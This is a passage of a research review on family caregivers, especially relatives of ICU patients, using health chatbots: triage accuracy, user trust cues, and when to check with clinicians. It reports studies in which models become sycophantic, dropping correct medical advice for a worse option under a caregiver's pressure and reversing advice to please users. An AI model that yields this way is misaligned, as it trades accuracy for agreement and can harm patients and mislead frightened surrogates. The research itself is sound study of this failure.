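To find out what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited the model's replies.

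The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused its answer on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

The most dangerous example concerned bleeding around the brain. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The first participant had no way of knowing that sudden onset is an important warning sign, but a doctor would probably have asked about it.

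Some people got the conversation back on track after the model misread their symptoms, and one seems to have held back information on purpose to test the model's suggestions.

An ICU relative's task is different because the patient usually already has a diagnosis. The relative is more likely to ask what it means than to work out what it is, which should make the questions easier. However, the participants in this experiment left out relevant facts even though they had all of them on the page, and a relative may have only a partly remembered conversation to rely on. Relatives are also likely to be frightened, which the participants had no reason to be.

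### Tests of newer models

The three models date from 2024, and later ones contain more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a large trial with lay users, compared three chatbots offered to US adults on Google's Health App. One had minimal instructions, and the other two took people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the medical safety and appropriateness of the conversations as similarly high in all three groups. They found the structured conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and people who had them more often felt prepared. Structure may therefore help with the problem of missing details, but the trial did not test whether people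 who felt prepared had also understood the illness correctly.

Other 2026 studies tested newer models on triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined the health tool that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 (52%) of its 64 responses to clear emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

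Those 64 responses came from only four cases, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The two asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool made no such error in 128 responses.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases, in one version each, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergencies, the share of responses that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

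| How the researchers asked | Emergency responses scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, with a forced choice and no clarifying questions | 17% |
| A patient-style message, with a free reply | 50% |
| The same patient-style message, with a forced choice | 21% |

The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every one of those replies told the patient to see someone within two days. The typical advice was to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared, but the graders had to score only the main recommendation. A clinician who reviewed two of these replies considered both safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that the result for ChatGPT Health was wrong, but their results make it hard to treat 52% as a general failure rate for health chatbots.

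Newer models still differ in how often they recommend care that is not urgent enough. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 8% of its responses to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each percentage comes from 50 responses, so the gaps between the models are uncertain.

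Triage matters less to a family whose relative is already in intensive care, but one finding still applies. 60% of the free replies gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading. Such advice is useful only if the person asking can supply that information. Someone at home may have a glucose meter, but an ICU patient's relative would have to ask the nurse.

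### When the caregiver wants a particular answer

Unlike the people in the tests described so far, caregivers often have a reason to prefer one answer to another. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a mild version of this pressure by adding remarks to some cases, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was not serious. In cases where the physicians had accepted two levels of urgency, the remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still at a level the physicians had accepted. The remarks had no significant effect on the clear cases.

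Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, applied stronger and more persistent pressure. They built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works, with equal numbers about older adults, children and animals. Each case had a recommended action and a worse alternative. They used an LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, to simulate the caregiver. In the neutral version, the caregiver asked what to do and then followed up on the advice. In the pressure version, the caregiver expressed a preference for the worse option and held to it for up to five messages. The medical facts stayed the same throughout, and the model under test had them from the start. The researchers used another LLM, GPT-6 Luna, to judge whether each reply recommended appropriate care.

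The table covers only cases in which a model's first reply to the neutral question was appropriate. It shows the share of those cases in which the model had recommended inappropriate care by its fifth reply.

| Model | Older adults, neutral | Older adults, caregiver prefers worse option | Children, neutral | Children, caregiver prefers worse option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 5% | 11% | 10% | 21% |
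| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 33% | 7% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 35% | 5% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 37% | 33% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16% | 68% | 26% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49% | 77% | 36% | 75% |

Muse Spark 1.3 was swayed by the caregiver's preference least often. Claude Sonnet 5 was swayed in about two-thirds of cases, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B, a much weaker model that also made frequent errors when the caregiver stated no preference. Kimi K2.5 made many errors without a stated preference, and adding one raised its error rate by only seven or eight percentage points.

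Models seldom gave in on their first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 had given in by its first reply in 7% of cases, by its second in 42% and by its fifth in 70%, across all three kinds of case, including those about animals. In one conversation, it offered acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was only spitting up milk, while still stating objections that a caregiver might overlook.

The simulated caregiver's request affected the failure rate more than how she spoke. When she expressed fear or guilt, or claimed to know the patient best, without asking for the worse option, the failure rate rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points on average. Of the ways she pressed for the worse option, citing practical difficulty raised the failure rate most. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 65% when she preferred the worse option and also doubted that the better one was manageable, compared with 34% when she expressed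 only the preference.

These percentages may overstate the effect of pressure. Two medical trainees checked 30 pairs of conversations, each pair with one neutral conversation and one with pressure. The researchers had chosen neutral conversations in which the automatic judge found no failures, but each trainee found eight. In the conversations with pressure, the judge and one trainee counted 14 failures and the other trainee counted 13. The trainees also found that failures were common under pressure, but their counts differed less between the two conditions than the judge's did, and with only 30 pairs that smaller difference could have been due to chance.

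Simulated caregivers may also behave differently from real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an LLM playing the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Real caregivers might give up after one objection or argue more cleverly than the simulated ones did. Mishra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

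A relative of an ICU patient can't start or stop a treatment on a chatbot's advice, as a parent at home sometimes can. The greater risk for a surrogate is that she arrives at a family meeting with a chatbot's support for what she already wanted. A surrogate should speak for the patient, but when a simulated caregiver of an older adult pressed for the worse option, fewer than one in five of the models' final replies examined included a question about the patient's wishes or a suggestion to check them. The models' failure rate rose by about the same amount whether the preference came from the patient or from a caregiver.

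Instructing the chatbot to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences helped somewhat. In the cases about children, this cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57% to 42% when the caregiver combined a preference with one of the communication styles.

### Safer and harder questions

No study here compares error rates across the kinds of questions that ICU relatives themselves ask. Hunter and colleagues classed 45% of the parents' questions as about treatments and 17% as about prognosis. Their high accuracy figure covers both, but eight errors are too few to compare question types. Any ranking of question types by error rate is therefore partly an inference from how the tests worked.

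Questions about a term or a device are probably the safest. A caregiver who asks what sepsis is or what a ventilator does doesn't need to describe the patient, so she can't leave out a vital detail. She also has little reason to hope for a particular answer. The general questions in Yildirim and colleagues' study were probably most like these, and four of the five chatbots scored well on them.

A question about the patient's test results is riskier because the answer depends on what the caregiver passes on. Exact figures seem to help. In the ChatGPT Health test, accuracy across all the clear cases was 78% when the case included findings such as laboratory values and vital signs, and 55% when it included only symptoms and history. Accuracy did not improve for the emergencies, however, where the tool's answers sometimes identified a worrying result and then explained it away.

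The stroke study has the most detailed scores for prognosis, though it included only four questions on the subject. Three of the four graders gave these answers their lowest or joint-lowest overall score, while the fourth gave them a joint-highest score. The three stricter graders all marked the answers down for clarity and sources. Accuracy mostly didn't account for the low marks, as three of the four graders scored it 4.5 out of 5.

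A daughter could therefore get an accurate answer from GPT-4o about what usually happens after this operation and still not know how likely her father is to recover. His chances depend on his age, his scans and how he has done over the last few days. Li and colleagues recommend that clinicians deal directly with questions about prognosis, treatment decisions and end-of-life care, but their test was not designed to show how DeepSeek would answer the hardest of these.

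A choice between treatments combines several of these difficulties, because it depends on the patient's condition and wishes, and the caregiver may already lean one way. The closest evidence comes from neutral questions about older adults and children, to which every model except Qwen 3 8B gave an appropriate first reply in 80% to 99% of cases. However, those models had a complete and accurate description of the patient. A caregiver who asks neutrally is likely to get a better answer than one who argues for a preferred option, but she would still need to ask the doctors whether the chatbot had the facts right.

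## How people without medical training judge an answer

A caregiver usually asks a chatbot about something she doesn't know, so she can rarely tell from the content whether the answer is right. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024) reports on a patient who asked GPT-4 about long-standing neck pain while a doctor read the replies. GPT-4 suggested a painkiller such as ibuprofen, which seemed right to the patient. The doctor said this advice was wrong, explaining that someone who takes ibuprofen constantly will need higher and higher doses. The patient found this explanation convincing.

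However, the patient could not check the doctor's explanation either, and Du and colleagues caution against treating it as a verified fact about the drug. The patient judged both pieces of advice by how plausible they sounded and who gave them. Readers can see features like these, called cues, without knowing the subject, but a cue helps only if it differs between right and wrong answers.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

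In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their ratings, 56% of the answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The low-accuracy group ranged from answers most of the physicians were unsure about to answers they thought were wrong.

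About 100 people recruited online each read ten questions with answers from either a doctor or GPT-3, and guessed who had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers and 50% to 53% of the time for GPT-3's, which is no better than chance. They were about as confident in their wrong guesses as in their right ones.

This result may not hold for current chatbots, because GPT-3's answers were as short as the doctors', at 40 to 47 words on average. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medicines and found that the chatbot's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77. Its evaluators, who ranged from beginner to expert, recognised the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time. A caregiver who opens ChatGPT already knows she is talking to a chatbot, so the ratings from a second group of 96 people matter more to her. They rated the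 answers without knowing who had written them, while imagining that they were the patient.

| Average rating | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

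People rated GPT-3's high-accuracy answers significantly above the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and its low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors'. Preferring GPT-3 was not necessarily a mistake, since physicians who rated the same material without knowing its source found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. It is more worrying that people trusted the answers physicians doubted only 0.2 points less than the high-accuracy ones on a five-point scale, and said they would follow them almost as readily (last two columns).

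Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured more directly how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, though not only with health questions. They showed 122 US adults answers from three older LLMs to exam and trivia questions, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and telling them apart perfectly gives 1.

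The participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence (the probability a model assigned to its own answer) scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations did not convey to readers.

In the earlier example of 100 answers, ten of them wrong, the caregiver doubted 20 answers, including eight of the ten errors. Her AUC is about 0.83, if ties count as half. If her AUC were 0.60 and she still doubted 20 answers, she would catch only about four of the errors, compared with two if she had picked the 20 at random. If she had time to ask a doctor about five of those 20 answers, she could expect to find one error.

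People did better in *But it sounded confident*, a survey by Denecke and Gabarron (2026). Its 115 participants, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, read 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. They rated the advice accurate in 23% of their judgements of the five inaccurate replies, and not accurate in 14% of their judgements of the ten accurate replies. These rates are approximate because Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without a clinician's review.

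The result was probably better because most adults know something about heartburn and fever. The bad advice was accepted by 11% of people for heartburn, 27% for chest pain and 36% for the headache. Ventilator settings and the chance of surviving sepsis are further from everyday experience than any of these symptoms. The judgement of an ICU patient's relative is therefore probably closer to what Steyvers and colleagues measured, although they did not test ICU questions.

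### Fluency, tone and length

In the second of Shekar and colleagues' experiments, readers found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. On average, they rated the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers 4.58 out of 5, the low-accuracy ones 4.48, and the doctors' answers 3.97. Scores on a standard readability formula did not differ significantly. Readers may have noticed the polish of the writing, since the doctors had typed quickly and sometimes misspelled words. The low-accuracy answers were nearly as clear as the accurate ones, so readers could not use clarity to tell them apart.

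The evidence on confident tone is mixed. In a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' explanations opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. People were clearly more confident when the statement expressed more certainty. Denecke and Gabarron's participants tended to find the chatbot confident whether its reply was assertive or tentative, and tone made little difference to how they judged it.

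These findings are compatible if people notice a plain "I am not sure" but overlook a "might" in the middle of a paragraph. Alternatively, Denecke and Gabarron's design may have hidden an effect, because tone, accuracy and disclaimers varied together across the 15 exchanges. An admission of doubt can guide a caregiver only if the chatbot makes it when the answer is doubtful. A later section covers attempts to make chatbots do this.

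The evidence on length is more consistent. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, short ones and bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

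Chatbots write long answers by default. According to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, their answers tend to be longer than physicians', and people have often judged them more complete and more helpful. The extra detail can help someone whose doctor spent three minutes explaining, but the patient with neck pain complained that GPT-4 gave too much to read, while a doctor would get to the point.

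Cues such as length, structure and warmth may explain why the ICU relatives in Li and colleagues' study preferred DeepSeek's answers to a clinician's. But the study did not vary these cues separately, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Warmth

In *One Question, Four Voices*, Ni, Park and colleagues (2026) compared how four sources write to family caregivers. They collected other caregivers' replies to 85 questions that relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions had posted on a support forum. They then asked four physicians and GPT-4 to answer the same questions, telling both to imagine the caregiver in their office and be empathetic and accurate. The fourth source was CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that first looked up similar forum discussions.

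The other caregivers wrote about their own experience. One, for example, had fitted door locks high up so that she could sleep. The physicians were brief and practical. GPT-4's replies were about 180 words longer than the physicians' and typically opened with sympathy, then listed steps. On a politeness scale from 0 to 1, both chatbots averaged about 0.93, significantly higher than the forum replies, and they also scored higher for empathy and encouragement. An LLM assigned these scores, and on a subset they agreed closely with the scores of three human raters. Giving CareGPT access to caregivers' own discussions hardly changed how it wrote.

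A family caregiver therefore always gets a reply with a professional's formality and plenty of kind words. A doctor's warmth may be a sign that he has thought about her father, but warmth is part of a chatbot's usual style, so it doesn't help her judge whether the answer is right. Ni and colleagues compared only the texts and did not ask caregivers which they trusted.

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied trust in chatbots among 24 people, mostly young and living in the UK, who used one for emotional support at least weekly. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, shared their chats and then gave interviews. The chatbots' personal, positive language seemed to build trust and make people more likely to forget that they were talking to a machine.

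These users were looking for support, not checking facts, so the finding may not apply to a question about sepsis. But a relative of an ICU patient may want both support and facts in the same conversation. After feeling comforted by a chatbot, they might be slower to doubt what it says next about the prognosis.

### Agreement with the doctor and with one's own view

Agreement with a doctor is potentially the most useful cue a caregiver has, because it is the only cue in this section that draws on medical knowledge. It led one of the cancer patients in Türkiye to consult her chatbot more. None of the experiments in this section tested how such agreement affects trust, but Shekar and colleagues tested a related effect by telling a third group of 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. The doctor label significantly raised trust in GPT-3's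 high-accuracy answers but not in its low-accuracy ones.

A chatbot's agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence than it seems if the caregiver has told the chatbot what the doctor said. Suppose a son types that the doctors think his mother has pneumonia and asks what is wrong with her lungs. The chatbot will probably explain pneumonia. He learns what the word means, but he doesn't get a second opinion, because the diagnosis came from his own message. He may also be comparing the reply with something the doctor never said, since relatives of ICU patients often misunderstand what they hear.

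A match with the user's own belief is even less informative. The patient with neck pain noticed that GPT-4 would reverse its advice when the user seemed to want a different answer, and attributed this to a wish to please. A caregiver who has not noticed this sycophancy may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation of her own belief.

People can have good reason to doubt a model's answer without knowing the right one. On the exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues let people replace the model's answer with their own, and people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. Where they changed it, the model had been right only 39% of the time, compared with about half overall, so their doubts had some basis. But their own answers were right even less often, at 33%. People with doubts like these would do better to ask someone who knows than to trust their own answer.

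### Visible sources and past mistakes

Some of the UK parents of children with rheumatic diseases wanted a chatbot to give its sources. References give caregivers something to check, but they can also reassure readers who never open them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, summarise earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once people looked up the references and found them wrong. A later section discusses sources as a design feature.

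Ryser and colleagues studied what happens to trust after a chatbot makes a mistake. In late 2024 and early 2025, they surveyed 192 people online, nearly all from Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their everyday use of ChatGPT, not specifically for health. About two-thirds of those who used LLMs said they had come across hallucinations.

Of the users, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen a little and 31% said it had fallen significantly. Some of the 49% may never have noticed a hallucination, and so had no reason to trust AI less. Some of the 31% lost trust when they saw the example in the questionnaire. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given her now made her feel insecure. Evidently, she had trusted the answers without knowing how often they were wrong.

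Past experience is a fair guide when users find out which answers were wrong. Among people who had encountered hallucinations, more than half recognised them by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Ryser and colleagues see intuition as a quick check on plausibility and recommend it when people can't verify an answer, though they acknowledge that it can create false confidence. Intuition works best on wrong answers that look odd, because plausible ones don't raise suspicion.

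Unnoticed errors make a chatbot's record look better than it is. If a caregiver gets ten wrong answers in a hundred and notices three, the chatbot will seem to her to be right 97% of the time instead of 90%. She may notice fewer errors when she asks about intensive care than when she asks about recipes or her own job, where mistakes soon become obvious. She could then trust its medical answers because it did well on familiar subjects, even though she has no way to check them.

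Having used a chatbot before does not by itself seem to make people trust chatbots more. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people who had asked one for medical advice trusted the replies no more than those who had not. Age and self-rated health literacy made no significant difference either. But Denecke and Gabarron asked only whether people had ever used a chatbot for medical advice, not whether they depended on one.

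### Habitual dependence on AI

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied "learned dependency", the habit of relying on AI to solve problems. They ran one experiment with 338 students on a university business course and another with 563 US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions for a patient next to a version written by GPT-4o. The originals came from a research database of intensive care records. Participants were randomly assigned either a correct version or one with important medical details deliberately changed, in three places for the students and six for the online workers. Some versions also had key passages in bold. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Before the task, the students also rated how much they depended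 on AI.

In both experiments, people trusted the correct versions more than the altered ones, but the gap narrowed as dependency rose. Calculated from the published regression results, the gap is 2.107 − 0.399 × dependency for the students and 0.203 − 0.459 × dependency for the online workers.

What these formulas mean depends on how the researchers entered the dependency score. According to the paper, they centred it in both experiments, which means subtracting the average so that zero stands for a person of average dependency. The online workers' results fit that description. The students' do not, because the margin of error around 2.107 is several times too wide for an effect at the average. It is about right if the score still ran from 1 to 5, so that 2.107 describes an imaginary student with a score of zero. On that reading, the gap in trust between correct and altered versions was as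 follows:

| Dependency on AI | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.71 points (score of 1) | 0.54 points (one standard deviation below average) |
| Middle | 0.91 points (score of 3) | 0.20 points (average) |
| High | 0.11 points (score of 5) | −0.14 points (one standard deviation above average) |

The columns are not directly comparable because the students' figures cover the whole scale and the workers' figures cover only its middle part. The workers' standard deviation, about 0.74, is estimated from the margins of error. It is safer to read the small negative figure as little or no difference than as a sign that highly dependent workers trusted the altered text slightly more.

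The gap in trust between correct and altered versions narrowed mainly because more dependent people trusted the altered versions more. For each extra point of dependency, trust in an altered version was 0.28 points higher among the students and 0.82 points higher among the workers. Trust in a correct version was 0.12 points lower among the students and 0.36 points higher among the workers.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers measured dependency rather than assigning it, so something else about these people may explain the pattern. In the student experiment, the questions about dependency and trust overlapped so much that they may have measured nearly the same thing. In the second experiment, two of the four trust items were about AI tools in general, and the accuracy of one summary should barely affect those answers. This may be why accuracy mattered less to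 the workers, even though their altered texts had twice as many errors. People who tend to agree with any statement would also score high on both dependency and trust whatever they had read, which could explain part of the pattern. Still, the same interaction appeared in two very different groups.

Bold text made no significant difference to trust in either experiment, and it did not help the more dependent participants tell the versions apart. For the online workers, it marked all six places where an altered version was wrong. Bold type may draw attention to a sentence without suggesting that it is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues note that the result applies only to bold text and that stronger visual cues might work better.

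All the participants could see the hospital's original text on the screen, so they could find the errors by comparing two documents, even with little medical knowledge. Caregivers rarely have this advantage. A relative who asks ChatGPT about a drug can compare the answer only with her memory of what the doctor said. If dependent users miss changed details with the original in front of them, they will probably miss more without it.

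### Stress, fatigue and hope

None of the studies in this section measured how stress, fatigue or hope affects the way relatives of intensive care patients judge a chatbot's answer, so any such effect has to be inferred. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study were imagining someone else's problem, and Ahmed and colleagues list fear, urgency, stress and hope among the things their scenarios left out.

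Fatigue probably makes people rely more on cues, because noticing that an answer is long and well organised takes much less effort than comparing it with a doctor's explanation. In earlier research that Ryser and colleagues review, people often relied on trust instead of checking when they were short of time or mentally overloaded, as people at a hospital bedside often are.

High stakes may instead make people trust an answer less. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said he trusted ChatGPT 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, and 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. It makes sense to want more certainty before acting when more depends on an answer, even though the answer is no less likely to be right. But general wariness doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a frightened relative who doubts everything will reject right answers too.

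Hope may especially affect how relatives judge answers about prognosis. A daughter who longs for her father to recover may readily accept an encouraging answer but look for faults in a discouraging one. She may also ask whether he could still pull through instead of asking neutrally what usually happens to patients like him, and a sycophantic chatbot may give a similarly hopeful answer. If hope works this way, relatives will be least inclined to question a prognosis when it is wrongly optimistic. Fear could have the opposite effect on someone who expects the worst.

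## When people check a chatbot's answer, and with whom

A caregiver who doubts an answer still has to decide whether to ask a clinician about it. One who has no doubts may need to ask anyway if a great deal depends on the answer. A simple rule combines the two considerations. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong in a way that matters, d is the chance that the clinician corrects it, L is the loss from acting on the wrong answer, and c is the burden of asking. The left side is the average loss that checking prevents.

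Most reasons people gave for checking or not checking concern one of these quantities. A parent who thinks the illness is too rare for a chatbot believes p is high. A mother who fears serious harm is thinking of L. The Istanbul mothers' reluctance to disturb physicians is part of c.

The rule assumes that the caregiver would act on the answer if she didn't check it. It leaves out the reassurance she might get from asking a clinician, and the chance that the clinician would mistakenly replace a right answer with a wrong one.

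In a short conversation, c includes the other questions the caregiver won't have time to ask. So if all her questions take about the same time, she should start with those that have the highest p × d × L.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a daughter sees "PEEP 8" on her father's ventilator. A chatbot explains that PEEP is the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths, and that 8 is a moderate setting. A week later she asks the chatbot whether he is likely to live at home again. It says this is very unlikely, and she is inclined to agree to withdraw life support.

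All the numbers in the table are invented. One unit of loss is the trouble of asking a nurse a quick question.

| | Ventilator setting | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the answer is wrong | 5% | 30% |
| d, chance that the clinician corrects it | 90% | 30% |
| L, loss from acting on it | 10 | 1,000 |
| c, cost of asking | 1 | 20 |
| p × d × L | 0.45 | 90 |
| Better choice | Don't ask | Ask |
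| Asking is worthwhile if p is above | 11% | 7% |
| What she believes p is | 20% | 5% |
| p × d × L as she sees it | 1.8 | 15 |
| What she does | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Loss from misjudging p | 0.55 | 70 |

A nurse can easily correct a wrong explanation of PEEP, so d is high. It is much lower for the prognosis because the doctor may also be uncertain, and because family meetings reduced large misunderstandings by only about a quarter in Vick and colleagues' study. A direct question might reduce them more.

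The daughter misjudges p in both cases. She overestimates it for the ventilator, perhaps because she has just caught the chatbot in a mistake about something else, so she asks an unnecessary question and loses about half a unit. She underestimates it for the prognosis, perhaps because the answer was long and fluent, so she skips a check worth 70 units on average. When L is large, doubting the chatbot too much does much less harm than doubting it too little.

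However, a caregiver who is certain, and so believes p is zero, will never ask, because the left side of the rule is then zero no matter how large L is.

A caregiver can probably see what depends on an answer more easily than she can judge how likely it is to be wrong, which is an argument for fixed rules based on L alone. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) quotes such a rule from Naheed Ali, a physician in Miami, who warned patients never to use AI to change, stop or double up on a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to ask a clinician about any answer that could change what she agrees to, however sure she feels.

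### What a wrong answer can do in intensive care

Relatives in an ICU don't give the drugs or set the ventilator, so for many questions L is smaller than it would be at home.

The harm from a wrong answer can be very large when the relative is a surrogate, because she consents to or refuses treatment for the patient. A chatbot's mistaken account of a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for long-term ventilation, could lead her to refuse one. An overly pessimistic answer could lead her to agree to withdraw treatment from a patient who might have recovered, a decision nobody can reverse. She could also agree to weeks of treatment that the patient would not have wanted if the answer is too hopeful. She may also regret her decision for years.

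A wrong answer, even about a minor matter, can also damage the daughter's confidence in her father's medical team. If a chatbot wrongly describes one of his drugs as outdated, she can't stop the drug, but she may begin to wonder what else the doctors have got wrong, and then discount what they say about his chances.

Most of these losses arise only when there is a decision to make, so the family and staff have some time to find the error. Doctors normally discuss the prognosis with a surrogate before withdrawing life support, and that conversation may reveal a wrong belief even if she asks no questions. But such conversations often fail to correct misunderstandings, so relying on them is risky.

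The caregiver also feels the embarrassment of asking right away, while much of L falls on the patient, later if at all. For that reason, even a devoted relative might check less than the rule recommends.

### Following up with a doctor

Surveys of the general public give some idea of how often people see a clinician after asking a chatbot. They mostly concern people's own health, and all rely on self-reports.

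KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults between late February and early March. About 29% had used AI for information or advice about their physical health in the past year. Of those 407 people, 58% (margin of error 6 percentage points) said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Follow-up was less common for mental health, at 42%.

People can follow up with a clinician without checking the chatbot's answer. Someone with a painful knee may ask a chatbot about it, see a doctor as he had already planned, and never mention the chatbot. In the same poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% said the same about getting test results before they could discuss them with one. Many of these people probably expected to see a clinician anyway. The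 42% who did not follow up include people with trivial questions, who were sensible not to ask a clinician.

The measure would be even less informative in an ICU. Relatives there meet nurses and doctors on most visits, so nearly all who used a chatbot could truthfully say they had spoken to a clinician afterward. The poll's question could not show which of them had mentioned the chatbot's answer.

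Access to a clinician seems to affect whether people check. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and about 21% had used it without following up, so roughly 58% of users in that age group did not follow up. Young users were also far more likely than users aged 50 and over to name the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason for turning to AI (38% against 6%). For them, checking included finding a doctor and often paying for one. Relatives of ICU patients have a doctor on the ward and pay no fee per question, but their conversations with the doctor are short and they fear being a nuisance.

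In late 2025, Gallup surveyed 5,660 US adults for a joint project with the non-profit West Health. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (West Health, 2026) reports that 14% of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its information or advice had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. It also reports that 84% still saw a provider. Because the two figures add up to nearly 100%, the 84% may simply be the people who said AI had not led them to skip a visit, and some of them may not have planned a visit at all.

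The 14% figure is useful because users themselves linked the missed visit to the chatbot, but it doesn't show how many of the visits were needed. West Health estimates that about 14 million people missed a visit this way, but 14% of the 66 million adults it counts as users of AI for health is about 9 million.

People who skipped a visit may have had little faith in the answer. Among recent users, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI health information, 34% distrusted it and the rest did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. And 27% said they had used AI partly because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit. Under the rule, someone with real doubts may still not check if c is high enough.

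Chatbots also influence whether some users check with a clinician at all. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 29% of US chatbot users had used one to help decide whether to go to a doctor or other provider. If a chatbot wrongly advises against going, the user is less likely to see a clinician who could catch the mistake.

### Surveys that asked about checking

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Of these, 12 (19%) had cross-checked its answers and 30 (48%) had followed its advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

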